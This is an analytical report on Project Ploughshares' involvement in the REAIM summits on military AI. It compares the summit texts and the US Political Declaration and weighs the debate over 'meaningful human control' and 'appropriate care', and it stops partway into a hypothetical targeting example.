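# Project Ploughshares and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI

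## Project Ploughshares and its part in the summits

Project Ploughshares is a Canadian peace research institute that studies weapons and argues for limits on them. Since 2023 it has taken part in the international summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Military Domain, or REAIM, where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss how armed forces should use AI. The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each ended with a non-binding text that governments could support. Branka Marijan, the institute's senior researcher on military technology, ran a panel at the first summit and has since argued that such texts do not replace binding law.

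Project Ploughshares, founded in 1976, is the peace research arm of the Canadian Council of Churches and works from a college on the University of Waterloo campus in Ontario. Anglicans, Catholics, Mennonites, Quakers and members of several other churches sit on its management committee. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, its operating fund that year was about 1.05 million Canadian dollars, with 74 per cent of the income from donations and 14 per cent from government grants. That money must also cover work on nuclear weapons, the arms trade, outer space and climate. Marijan, who holds a doctorate in conflict and security, leads the research on AI and other new military technologies. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that comes up repeatedly in her dealings with REAIM.

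Ploughshares is a campaigning organisation as well as a research institute. It belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also tries to maintain good relations with people who don't want such a treaty. In *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the institute's quarterly, The Ploughshares Monitor, Marijan called this the "Ernie Regehr"-style approach, after the co-founder and first executive director: academic rigour, attention to nuance, and writing that policymakers can use. "Even those with different points of view like to engage with us," she said. This is the institute's description of itself, but it has some support, since the Dutch government accepted its panel and the Canadian defence department funded its research.

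### How REAIM works

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM because they wanted states to discuss military AI in general, as the Singapore think tank RSIS explained in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Existing talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had focused on autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s. The wider scope matters because much of the AI used in recent wars has been decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions to a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces have used such systems for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine. Because a person still approves the strike, however quickly, these systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

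Working outside the CCW also changes how a text is adopted. The convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. At a REAIM summit, the hosts present a text and each government chooses whether to support it. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, reported for Reuters that 96 nations sent government representatives to Seoul. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) put the number supporting the final document at 61, so a consensus rule might have prevented its adoption.

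Those 61 governments publicly stated their political support for the text by endorsing it. They did not join a treaty, which would have given them duties under international law that the other parties could hold them to. They remain subject to the law of armed conflict, but they break no law if they later disregard whatever the new text adds.

The REAIM summits draw an unusually broad range of participants for meetings about weapons. Carnegie Council (2024), the New York ethics institute, described REAIM as one of the few venues where Chinese and American officials meet to discuss the governance of military AI. Companies also attend, both to discuss restraint and to promote their products. In Seoul, Korean firms exhibited their products to delegates in the hotel lobby throughout the two-day summit.

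### The Hague, 2023

A month before the first summit, CIGI and the Dutch embassy in Canada held a lunchtime event at the Rideau Club in Ottawa on trends in military AI. The Dutch ambassador, Ines Coppoolse, opened it, and Marijan was one of two speakers. The Dutch government organised many such events before the summit, and Marijan thought Canada could do the same if it wanted to lead on regulating military technology.

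The summit's organisers had also invited people and organisations known to follow the subject to propose panels. Marijan had published a report on responsible military uses of AI two years earlier, and Ploughshares had observed the UN talks on autonomous weapons for about eight years. The organisers accepted her proposal and supplied a room and audio-visual support, but did not pay for travel, lodging or food. Marijan used a research grant from MINDS, a Canadian Department of National Defence programme that was already funding her project on emerging technologies and great-power competition.

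Project Ploughshares is a peace institute, so its use of defence department money for travel raises a question about its independence. The same defence department programme also supported later Ploughshares reports on semiconductors and on human security in outer space, both of which the institute announced in The Ploughshares Monitor's *The human cost of the weapons trade* (2024). Marijan disclosed the source of the funds in print, and it is hard to find any sign that the grant softened her conclusions. She was more critical of governments after her trip to The Hague than before it.

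Marijan's panel was titled "Known Unknowns and Military AI". She both moderated and took part, and her job was to link the speakers' points. The other three panellists were Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London; Lode Dewaegheneire, a military advisor with Mines Action Canada; and Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council. They discussed technical, legal and humanitarian concerns about AI in defence. Their central point was that even a complete list of known concerns does not make the technology predictable, because war zones are volatile and an AI-enabled system may behave there in ways that nobody foresaw. If that is right, it limits what a commitment to "responsible" use can achieve, because a commander cannot take responsible precautions against behaviour that neither the developers nor the testers have seen.

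According to Marijan, the discussion "did descend into 'doom and gloom' territory" over the slow pace of regulation, but the audience stayed engaged and questions ran well past the allotted time.

She also liked much of the rest of the summit. She called the event "spectacular", praised its organisation, and credited it with drawing attention to technology that might not be ready for the battlefield or that armed forces should never use. Her favourite session may have been one on problems common to civilian and military AI regulation, since in her view governments too often set defence uses aside as a special case.

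Marijan was disappointed by how far apart the participants were in their views. She had arrived believing that there was wide agreement on the need for a "multilayered governance framework", meaning rules at more than one level. Instead, she said, "all we heard were nice commitments with no specific solutions or roadmap." She also found that not everyone there wanted to rein in military AI. Some of the scenarios presented in the plenary seemed to her to imply that AI would inevitably select and engage targets, and even that it was irresponsible not to consider the need for this.

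The disagreement about targets is surely the more serious of these two disappointments. Diplomats can tighten a vague commitment at the next meeting if their governments agree on its purpose. But a government that sees letting machines select targets as a military necessity has no reason to want a tighter text, and may well prefer a loose one. Marijan did not name the speakers she had in mind, and she was describing an impression ("seemed to indicate") to her own institute's magazine. Her account is good evidence of why her view changed, but weaker evidence of what the officials on stage believed.

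At the close of the summit, the Dutch government presented the summit's Call to Action, and the United States released a framework for a separate Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. Marijan granted that both contained important commitments, but she thought they lacked substance and that voluntary measures did not address the concern about harmful technology reaching the battlefield. Some of her colleagues in the Killer Robots campaign had hosted panels on regulation. Catherine Connolly, of the campaign's research branch, hoped that regulation would not be too difficult to achieve, but Marijan feared it would be.

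### Seoul, 2024

Much less is on record about Ploughshares at the second summit, held on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) counted about 2,000 attendees. In its annual report, Project Ploughshares included one sentence about its participation in the "Global Summit on Responsible Military AI in South Korea", where it was "one of few Canadian civil society voices" and argued for ethical frameworks and rules-based approaches. The entry does not name a representative or mention a panel, speech or side event. Given her job, Marijan is the most likely person to have attended, but this is an inference.

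The institute's magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor, also carried no article on Seoul in either of its two issues from the second half of the year, although it had covered the summit in The Hague with a full interview. The autumn issue may have gone to press too early, and Marijan's contribution to it dealt with the influence of startup culture on warfare. Timing is a less likely explanation for the winter issue, *Hope for a troubled world* (2024), which included a September webinar on arms exports and Marijan's testimony to a parliamentary committee in November. Her own article in that issue discussed human control over AI-enabled weapons and the wording of the US declaration, and ended by calling for a legally binding agreement. It did not discuss the Blueprint for Action, which governments had endorsed in Seoul two months before.

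In *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief for CIGI, Marijan (2025) named the summits among the venues where states can talk about military AI as a whole, and she called inclusive forums of this kind "critical". She reasoned that governments that distrust each other assume the worst about each other's systems, and that repeated meetings can weaken this assumption. She gave particular credit to diplomats from middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea, who often act as intermediaries and recast a debate in terms that both Western and non-Western governments can accept. She appears to value the meetings but think poorly of the documents they produce.

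### The Global Commission and A Coruña

Ploughshares also had contact with the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. The commission was set up to connect the communities working on military AI and to draft recommendations for states, armed forces and industry. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, served as its secretariat. The commission met in Washington, Seoul, Stellenbosch, Abu Dhabi and The Hague between July 2024 and June 2025, and closed in September 2025 after publishing its final report.

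Ploughshares was not formally part of the commission. *Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM's final report, lists 17 commissioners, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, and 31 expert advisers. Marijan is on neither list. Ploughshares is also not among those the commission thanked for commenting on its drafts, who include the International Committee of the Red Cross and the defence ministries of six countries. In its annual report, however, the institute claims that it took part in "high-level meetings" of the commission in Washington in 2024 and provided "expert guidance on international law and policy". This is consistent with its absence from the final report, since the commission brought outside experts into its meetings and symposia. Ploughshares gave its guidance as one of these outside participants, and no one has published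 what the guidance consisted of.

The strongest evidence of Marijan's involvement after The Hague concerns a symposium on 26 June 2025, the day after the commission's last meeting. HCSS's *GC REAIM Symposium* (2025), the programme, lists her on the first of two panels, "From Principles to Practice: Governing the Technical Realities of Military AI". Aaron Shull of CIGI was to moderate, and the other panellists were Natasha Karner of the Alan Turing Institute, the commissioner Jimena Viveros, and Jessica Dorsey, a law scholar at Utrecht University who advised the commission. The organisers asked them how governance frameworks could move from high-level principles to technical implementation, and what lessons could guide "responsible and enforceable practices" in defence. The question resembled Marijan's complaint after the first summit. Project Ploughshares' *GC REAIM Symposium* (2025), a short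 notice, also announced that she would present. Both documents predate the symposium, so they establish her place on the panel but not what she argued there. By then the secretariat was finalising the report, although a last round of comments followed in July and August.

The commission featured prominently at the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, where commissioners presented their report. HCSS (2026) took the report's mention in the summit's final text, the Pathways to Action, as proof of a direct contribution to policy. RSIS (2026), however, found that the text reflected the commission's guiding principles but left out three of its five core recommendations.

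Ploughshares has no documented role at the 2026 summit. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026 Program* (2026), issued three days before the opening, lists neither the institute nor Marijan, though it lists Schwarz, a panellist of hers in The Hague, as moderator of a session on autonomous weapons. The programme was incomplete, with one plenary still lacking speakers, and someone from Ploughshares could have attended without speaking. The day before the summit, CIGI and HCSS also ran a workshop on how to divide responsibility for a military AI system among the people who build, buy and use it. Marijan, a CIGI fellow, would have been a natural participant, but HCSS did not publish a list of participants.

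## What the summit texts and the US declaration ask of states

After the first summit, Marijan complained of commitments without a roadmap. The three summit texts and the US declaration are all public, and none is longer than 28 paragraphs, so anyone can check this complaint. The summit texts become more specific over time. In 2023 the endorsers mostly recognised that problems existed, and by 2026 they recommended audit trails and a responsible official in each government.

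Two of the four texts date from 16 February 2023, and writers often confuse them. The Call to Action was the outcome of the summit in The Hague, while the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was the State Department's own document. The Dutch government's statement on the summit named only the Call as the text that government representatives had agreed. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) describes the declaration as "first adopted" at the summit, but no other government had publicly joined it by then. Eight months later, the State Department had still announced no endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal note from the American Society of International Law.

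### The Call to Action

The REAIM Call to Action has 25 points and was open to governments, companies, universities and international organisations. In the first sixteen points, the endorsers mainly acknowledge, recognise or stress something. The other nine come under the heading "Our call to action", and most are invitations to do research, run training courses, exchange good practice and write national strategies.

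The endorsers stressed that armed forces should use AI in full accordance with international legal obligations, which already bound them. Their firmest promise is that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". They also supported human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". These limitations are the main difficulty with software that recommends targets faster than staff can check them, but the endorsers did not propose a way to deal with the problem.

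The Call uses the word "testing" once, in a warning that armed forces may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt AI without enough research, testing and assurance. The same point begins by warning that a force that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage. On training, the endorsers recognised that military users should understand a system's characteristics and limits, including the effects of biased data. The Call does not mention nuclear weapons.

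In the Call's third point, the endorsers concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what military AI will bring, which is close to what Marijan's panel argued at the same summit. They conclude that everyone should study the subject further, a milder conclusion than hers. Kahn, who favours the American declaration, judged that the Call mainly urges its signatories to acknowledge the importance of the issue and introduces no substantial new measures, and the wording supports her judgment.

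### The Political Declaration and its revision

The State Department based its declaration on existing Pentagon and NATO policies. Only states can endorse it. The February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had twelve points. Over the following months, American diplomats negotiated the wording with other governments. The November version, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures, lettered A to J, and six closing commitments.

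A comparison of the two versions suggests that the negotiators went from twelve principles to ten by deleting the one on nuclear weapons and moving the one on continued discussion into the closing commitments. The other ten survived with changes. This is simpler than the consolidation Kahn describes. The promise to continue discussions remains near the end of the text, although Depp (2024) wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the revision had abandoned it. The revision did drop a sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

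Some of the rewording made the declaration stronger. Developers' methods and data must now be transparent to a state's defence personnel as well as auditable by them. Training must address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. States should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians.

Other changes, however, weakened the text. "Effective steps" to ensure lawful use became "appropriate steps". Under the February version, states were to build systems that people could disengage or deactivate. The November version lists this ability only as an example of an appropriate safeguard. It also drops the words "including appropriate levels of human judgment" from the duty of personnel to exercise "appropriate care". Depp considered every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or exceedingly minor. That seems too generous, since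 the deleted words were the only explanation of "appropriate care", whose meaning is now in dispute.

The nuclear passage had committed states to human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Its language resembled the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it would have required little change from Washington. According to Depp, it was dropped because many of the other governments, including non-nuclear ones, thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them, an objection that had little to do with human control. Both Depp and Kahn urged the nuclear powers to make the commitment separately, and Kahn thought it "could be an easy win" because the United States, France and Britain already followed the principle.

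The US declaration's remaining provisions on testing go well beyond the Call. Under them, every military AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses, and states should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks (2023) add in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow. Their reading carries some weight because Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

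Their commentary also shows how the qualifying words limit the commitments. The declaration applies to everything from weapons to payroll software, so "appropriate" has to cover very different risks. States need only minimise "unintended" bias because an armed force may want some biases, for instance in promotion software that favours a particular career field. The transparency measure gives no access to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that each government judges its own compliance, using records that outsiders cannot see.

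The ten measures set out what states "should" do. In the closing commitments, the endorsers say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. But Steene and Jenks say the declaration adds no obligation under international law.

The endorsers held their first plenary outside Washington in March 2024. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration should be more than "just a piece of paper" (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024). The meeting set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on technical assurance, Austria led the one on oversight, which includes legal reviews, and Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covers training, documentation and "appropriate care". Mallory Stewart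 of the State Department valued the process because governments could talk to each other privately. This left no obvious place for an organisation like Project Ploughshares, even though its own government, Canada, was co-leading the work on "appropriate care", one of the phrases in dispute.

### The Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, after a series of regional consultations. There, REAIM (2024) issued the 20-paragraph Blueprint for Action. It separates the roles of governments and others a little more than the Call does, inviting states to "join" the text and companies, academics and civil society to "support and associate with" it.

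Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives in Seoul called the Blueprint more action-oriented than the earlier Call. There is a good case for that description. The Blueprint lists applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and cyber operations, and sets out six principles of responsible use. One states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which rules out an excuse that the Call had not. Another requires appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". The Blueprint also says that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces.

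The endorsers affirmed that armed forces must comply with international law when developing and using AI. They also encouraged effective legal reviews, in which a government examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare. The Call had not mentioned these reviews.

In the Blueprint's paragraph on testing, which looks like the most practical in the document, endorsers only "commit to engaging in further discussions" on developing measures such as rigorous test protocols, continuous monitoring, training programmes, national oversight and "clear accountability frameworks". A government that discusses testing but never tests anything has therefore met this commitment. The American declaration, ten months older, was more demanding on this subject. The Blueprint is more practical than the Call mainly because it gave governments a shared list of things to work on.

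The endorsers also brought back the principle of human control of nuclear weapons. Most of the wording is nearly identical to the passage that the negotiators had cut from the American declaration, but a new ending says that the principle is without prejudice to "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition seems meant to reassure governments that had feared the passage would legitimise the weapons, so careful drafting might have saved it in 2023.

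### The Pathways to Action

By the third summit, the endorsers were "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles. In the 28-paragraph REAIM Pathways to Action, they invite states, companies, academics and others to act. Most of what it adds concerns the internal workings of defence ministries.

States should conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare, whereas the Blueprint had only encouraged them to develop procedures for such reviews. They should write testing requirements into their procurement rules and limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Operators should complete structured training and familiarisation before they use a system in operations. Armed forces should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents. Each government could also designate a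 focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

An auditor or a member of parliament could ask about these measures. It is easier to establish that a ministry keeps no audit trail than that it lacks "appropriate human involvement". Some recommendations are less firm. States need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a focal point, and their legal reviews should be consistent with any obligations they already have.

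The record on human responsibility is mixed. One useful addition is that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The endorsers also want to avoid "accountability gaps", and they hold both states and individuals responsible for omissions as well as actions. But the Blueprint's words about human judgement and control over the use of force have been replaced by a statement that the degree of human involvement should depend on the context, the system's capabilities, the risks and human factors such as fatigue.

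The Pathways also drops the sentence on nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), it leaves out three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations: a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a centralised network of experts. The Pathways does reflect the other two, on anchoring military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility.

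RSIS attributes the nuclear omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals, noting that all of them opposed or abstained on a related UN resolution in 2025. This explains the absence of a treaty proposal well, but it is a weaker explanation for the loss of the milder sentence in the Blueprint, which the United States had endorsed only seventeen months earlier and had largely written itself. RSIS suggests that the dialogue mechanism and the expert network were left out because states were wary of the cost of new bodies. The Pathways does include knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, so part of the expert network idea survived in a looser form.

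### What none of the texts contains

None of the four texts prohibits any weapon or way of using one, not even autonomous weapons that attack people. The Blueprint and the Pathways include "verification" as a commitment or recommendation, but the term refers to engineering checks that a system meets its specification. None of the texts provides for inspections to check whether a state has done what it promised.

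The American declaration comes closest to a reporting requirement, with a promise to release appropriate information, but it sets no format or schedule and names no body to receive the information. Under the Pathways, states may share their policies and legal review methods "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to each other's facilities on the same condition. None of the four texts sets a deadline for any measure or a penalty for ignoring it.

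### Who endorsed them

Published counts of the Call's signatories vary. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the number at more than 60 countries on the closing day. The later legal note and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* both give 57, which is the better figure to use because it is more exact. Courthouse News reported that about twenty other nations attended without signing. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were among the notable countries not on the list, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

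The press figure of "about 60" for the Blueprint is the 61 of South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rounded.

The number of states endorsing the US declaration grew quickly at first. Kahn gives 31 countries for the announcement on 1 November 2023, while Steene and Jenks give 32. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* supports the lower number. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a statement with the same title as the declaration, listed 45 states in addition to the United States. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) and Breaking Defense both put the total at 54, including the United States, by the plenary in March.

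By the close of the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 states attending had signed the Pathways, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later RSIS counted 40. The official list, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), names 45, so the figure of 35 that still circulates is out of date. The signatories include Norway and the Philippines, which Depp had wanted Washington to recruit for its own declaration, but not Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which all endorsed the US declaration.

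| Text | Date | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 16 February 2023 | About 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Not confirmed |
| Political Declaration | 16 February 2023; revised November 2023 | 60 at the March 2024 plenary | 54 by March 2024 | Wrote and endorsed it | Not on the November 2023 list | Not on the November 2023 list | Endorsed |
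| Blueprint for Action | 10 September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026 | 85 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |

China's position is the one reports most often get wrong. China endorsed the Call in 2023 but did not endorse the two more specific texts that followed, the 2024 Blueprint and the third summit's text. The story in Dawn merges the first two summits, describing a single "blueprint for action" that about 60 nations supported without China. This wrongly implies that China was never part of the process. The United States endorsed the first two summit texts but not the third.

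## The objection that the commitments on human control are vague

The governments that endorsed these texts agreed that people stay responsible for what military AI does. They said much less about what a person must know or do before approving the use of force. Marijan has objected to this gap since the start of the REAIM process. In *Military AI and civilian protection*, an edited excerpt from a lecture she gave for Leiden University in the month of the first summit, Marijan (2023) warned that states had no common framework for deciding which systems were permissible or who was responsible for their effects. She wanted civilian protection and human control over functions such as target selection to guide the development of any military AI.

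One of her examples was the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike) used in Libya. It was unclear whether the drone could select a target without an operator. Another example was the Taliban gaining control of biometric databases on Afghan security personnel who had helped Western donor governments.

In *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, her article for Project Ploughshares' magazine in the winter of 2024, Marijan discusses the wording of the commitments. She compares it with the standard of "meaningful human control", the term many states and campaigners prefer.

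### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 and then developed it with Heather Roff, an American researcher on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control.

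Marijan takes five conditions from their work:

- The technology is predictable and reliable.
- The system is transparent, so that an operator can find out why it did something.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings in which it will operate.
- A person can act, and intervene, in time.
- Identifiable people are accountable for the result.

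Marijan calls these conditions "essential", but Roff and Moyes wrote only that such features enhance human control, and offered them as working tools for a negotiation. They admitted that it may be difficult to specify how much of each is enough, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, found the same weakness in the wider debate, where the principle was immensely popular but states did not agree on what it required. So meaningful human control is also vague, and Marijan's article doesn't really address this.

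Roff and Moyes were more definite in applying the standard to each individual attack, so a weapon could not start another attack without a human order and a fresh legal judgment. A general's approval of the whole campaign would not be enough. They conceded that nobody had settled how far apart the targets of a single attack could be, or how long it could last. Still, neither the Political Declaration nor the Blueprint contains a comparable rule.

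### The American terms and the case for them

Marijan criticizes two phrases in the declaration, "appropriate care" and "appropriate context-informed judgments", as "vague, lacking specific requirements for implementation". The U.S. State Department text gives some context for the second phrase by calling on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to make such judgments. It gives no similar context for "appropriate care".

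Researchers at the first summit had a similar complaint about the word "responsible". The Opinio Juris post *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, based on one of the summit's panels, argues that the word lets each state decide what counts as responsible and may undermine efforts to write binding rules.

Marijan attributes American resistance to meaningful human control mostly to interests. In her account, the US government fears that the standard would invite scrutiny of weapons it already has, and that human checks would slow response times when speed is a key selling point of military AI. Many in the West also expect China and Russia to ignore any restrictions. These concerns are serious, particularly for defences against incoming missiles, where a few seconds may decide the outcome, but they are less persuasive for a planned strike on a building.

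The United States has also made an argument of principle, which Marijan leaves out. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West 2024), a CIGI paper, summarises it from a 2018 American submission to the CCW. The United States argued that an operator can have complete control over a weapon and still use it with terrible judgment. What matters, on this view, is that the machine carries out the commander's intention and that the commander has thought about how, when, where and why to use it. The argument adds that the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations, so no single level suits them all.

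The distinction between control and judgment is a good one, and the argument supports a standard that varies with the situation. But a government could still write down what it expects for each type of weapon, so the argument does not justify leaving "appropriate care" undefined everywhere.

Roff has since criticized how campaigners use her own term, "meaningful human control". In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 blog post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she argued that the term had always meant processes and rules, not direct physical control over a weapon. Nobody has physical control over a stone once it leaves the sling. She thought it illogical, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system just because a person fires the mortar.

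Marijan reports these points fairly, but she omits a claim by Roff that is more damaging to her case: that meaningful human control and the Pentagon's "appropriate human judgment" are "essentially saying the same thing". If Roff is right, the two camps have spent years arguing over terminology. Roff's claim gives less support to the Political Declaration, however, because the negotiators removed the reference to human judgment from its measure on appropriate care.

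Diplomats at the CCW have since tried to combine the two vocabularies. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports growing support during 2025 for "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed the phrase, though India and Israel had reservations, and states disagreed over whether the law already required such control. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement afterwards that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. States evidently still disagree about what the phrase means.

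### West's reading of "appropriate care"

Leah West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, wrote her paper to support Canada's work on the declaration. The defence department programme that paid for Marijan's trip to The Hague helped fund the paper. West accepts that "appropriate care" is not a term in the law of armed conflict or international criminal law, and tries to use both to give it a meaning.

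In her reading, commanders and operators exercise appropriate care when they make conscious decisions about an AI system in a particular context. They must draw on their training, their knowledge of the system, the target and the surroundings, and the requirements of international humanitarian law. Before relying on AI for targeting, a commander should know:

- how many people or objects in the area are of doubtful status;
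- how well the system distinguishes combatants from civilians, and military from civilian objects;
- how often someone updates its data, and how it weighs new information against old;
- whether its settings favour holding back when a target is ambiguous;
- whether it can refrain from engaging some lawful targets, such as a school the enemy is using, when the rules of engagement demand it.

West argues that a commander may not rely on the system unless it can make these assessments at least as well as the people in the chain of command could in that situation. In her view, a commander who relies on it anyway has broken the law, even if no civilian dies. Armed forces would therefore need predictable systems, realistic training that counters automation bias, and enough discipline to accept risks to their own soldiers rather than use AI unlawfully.

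The five conditions are far more specific than anything in the declaration. Still, Marijan's objection applies more to the phrase about human control than to the document as a whole, since the declaration's measures on testing, auditable design, training and the ability to switch a system off together address much of what the conditions cover.

As a defence of the text, however, West's reading has two weaknesses: no government has to adopt it, and because she derives its content from existing law, a state that never endorsed the declaration would have the same duties. Some people who build these systems also want more guidance than the law provides. Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the arms company Saab, told the first summit that international humanitarian law "is not precise enough", according to Opinio Juris.

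### The working group and Marijan's proposals

Canada and Portugal, which led the declaration's working group on accountability, were responsible for putting the phrase into practice. According to Breaking Defense, the working groups were to spend about a year from March 2024 collecting views before a second international conference in 2025. West urged the accountability group to draw up best practices and to stop debating how much human involvement every use of AI requires.

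Canada and Portugal do not appear to have published any best practices or an agreed meaning of "appropriate care". In a 2025 submission to the UN, *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Canada supported human control and oversight and asked that future resolutions address automation bias. It mentioned neither the working group nor the declaration, although the submission was a natural place to report progress. The submission is two pages long, and the endorsers valued the privacy of their talks, so the group may have produced something and kept it private. A private understanding would not help outsiders judge whether a state had exercised appropriate care.

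Marijan wrote when the group was still new, and she both criticized the term and suggested ways to strengthen it. Her most important suggestion is to limit which decisions armed forces may delegate to autonomous weapons or let AI influence. She disagrees with West, who holds that a commander's liability does not depend on where in the process the human is involved. Marijan doubts that training and a predictable system are enough, because AI may change how people judge life-and-death questions.

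She also wants malfunction checks that leave people able to intervene, clearly defined responsibilities for commanders, and external review. She argues that appropriate care in war should centre on civilians, as it centres on patients in medicine. External review is the clearest advance on the declaration, under which a state audits itself. The treaty she wants would also ban systems without "sufficient levels of human control". This proposal is less exact, because somebody would still have to define "sufficient", a problem Roff and Moyes left open in 2016.

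### Decision-support systems and the 2025 submission

The debate over these terms began with autonomous weapons, but in 2025 Project Ploughshares extended it to software that only recommends targets. The UN secretary-general had asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons and received 49 submissions, 31 of them from states, according to Bruun and colleagues. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, Ploughshares put decision-support systems first among its concerns.

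The Ploughshares submission named two targeting tools, Lavender and Gospel, as "reportedly used in Gaza". Ploughshares objected that outsiders know little about how operators decide whether to approve a target, how often they reject a recommendation, or whether they understand how the software reached it. It warned of "rubber-stamping", where a person approves targets with only superficial oversight. The submission presented this as a risk and gave no evidence of its own about how Israeli operators used either tool.

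Elke Schwarz, Marijan's fellow panellist in The Hague, pointed out on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that AI systems need frequent updates, each of which may compromise something that worked before (Schwarz 2024). An operator's training can therefore go out of date while the software is still in use. Schwarz also expects armed forces to use these tools increasingly to find new targets, not just to recognise known ones.

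Ploughshares' proposals are weaker than its criticism. It asked states to work towards norms, regulations and training that would improve operators' understanding, counter automation bias and ensure "genuine human engagement". But "genuine" is no easier to measure than "appropriate", and the declaration already provides for training against automation bias.

### A target approved within seconds

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a decision-support system identifies a house as a weapons store. An operator sees the house's location and a confidence score and approves the strike eight seconds later. She has completed her training, the army has tested the software, and a log records her decision.

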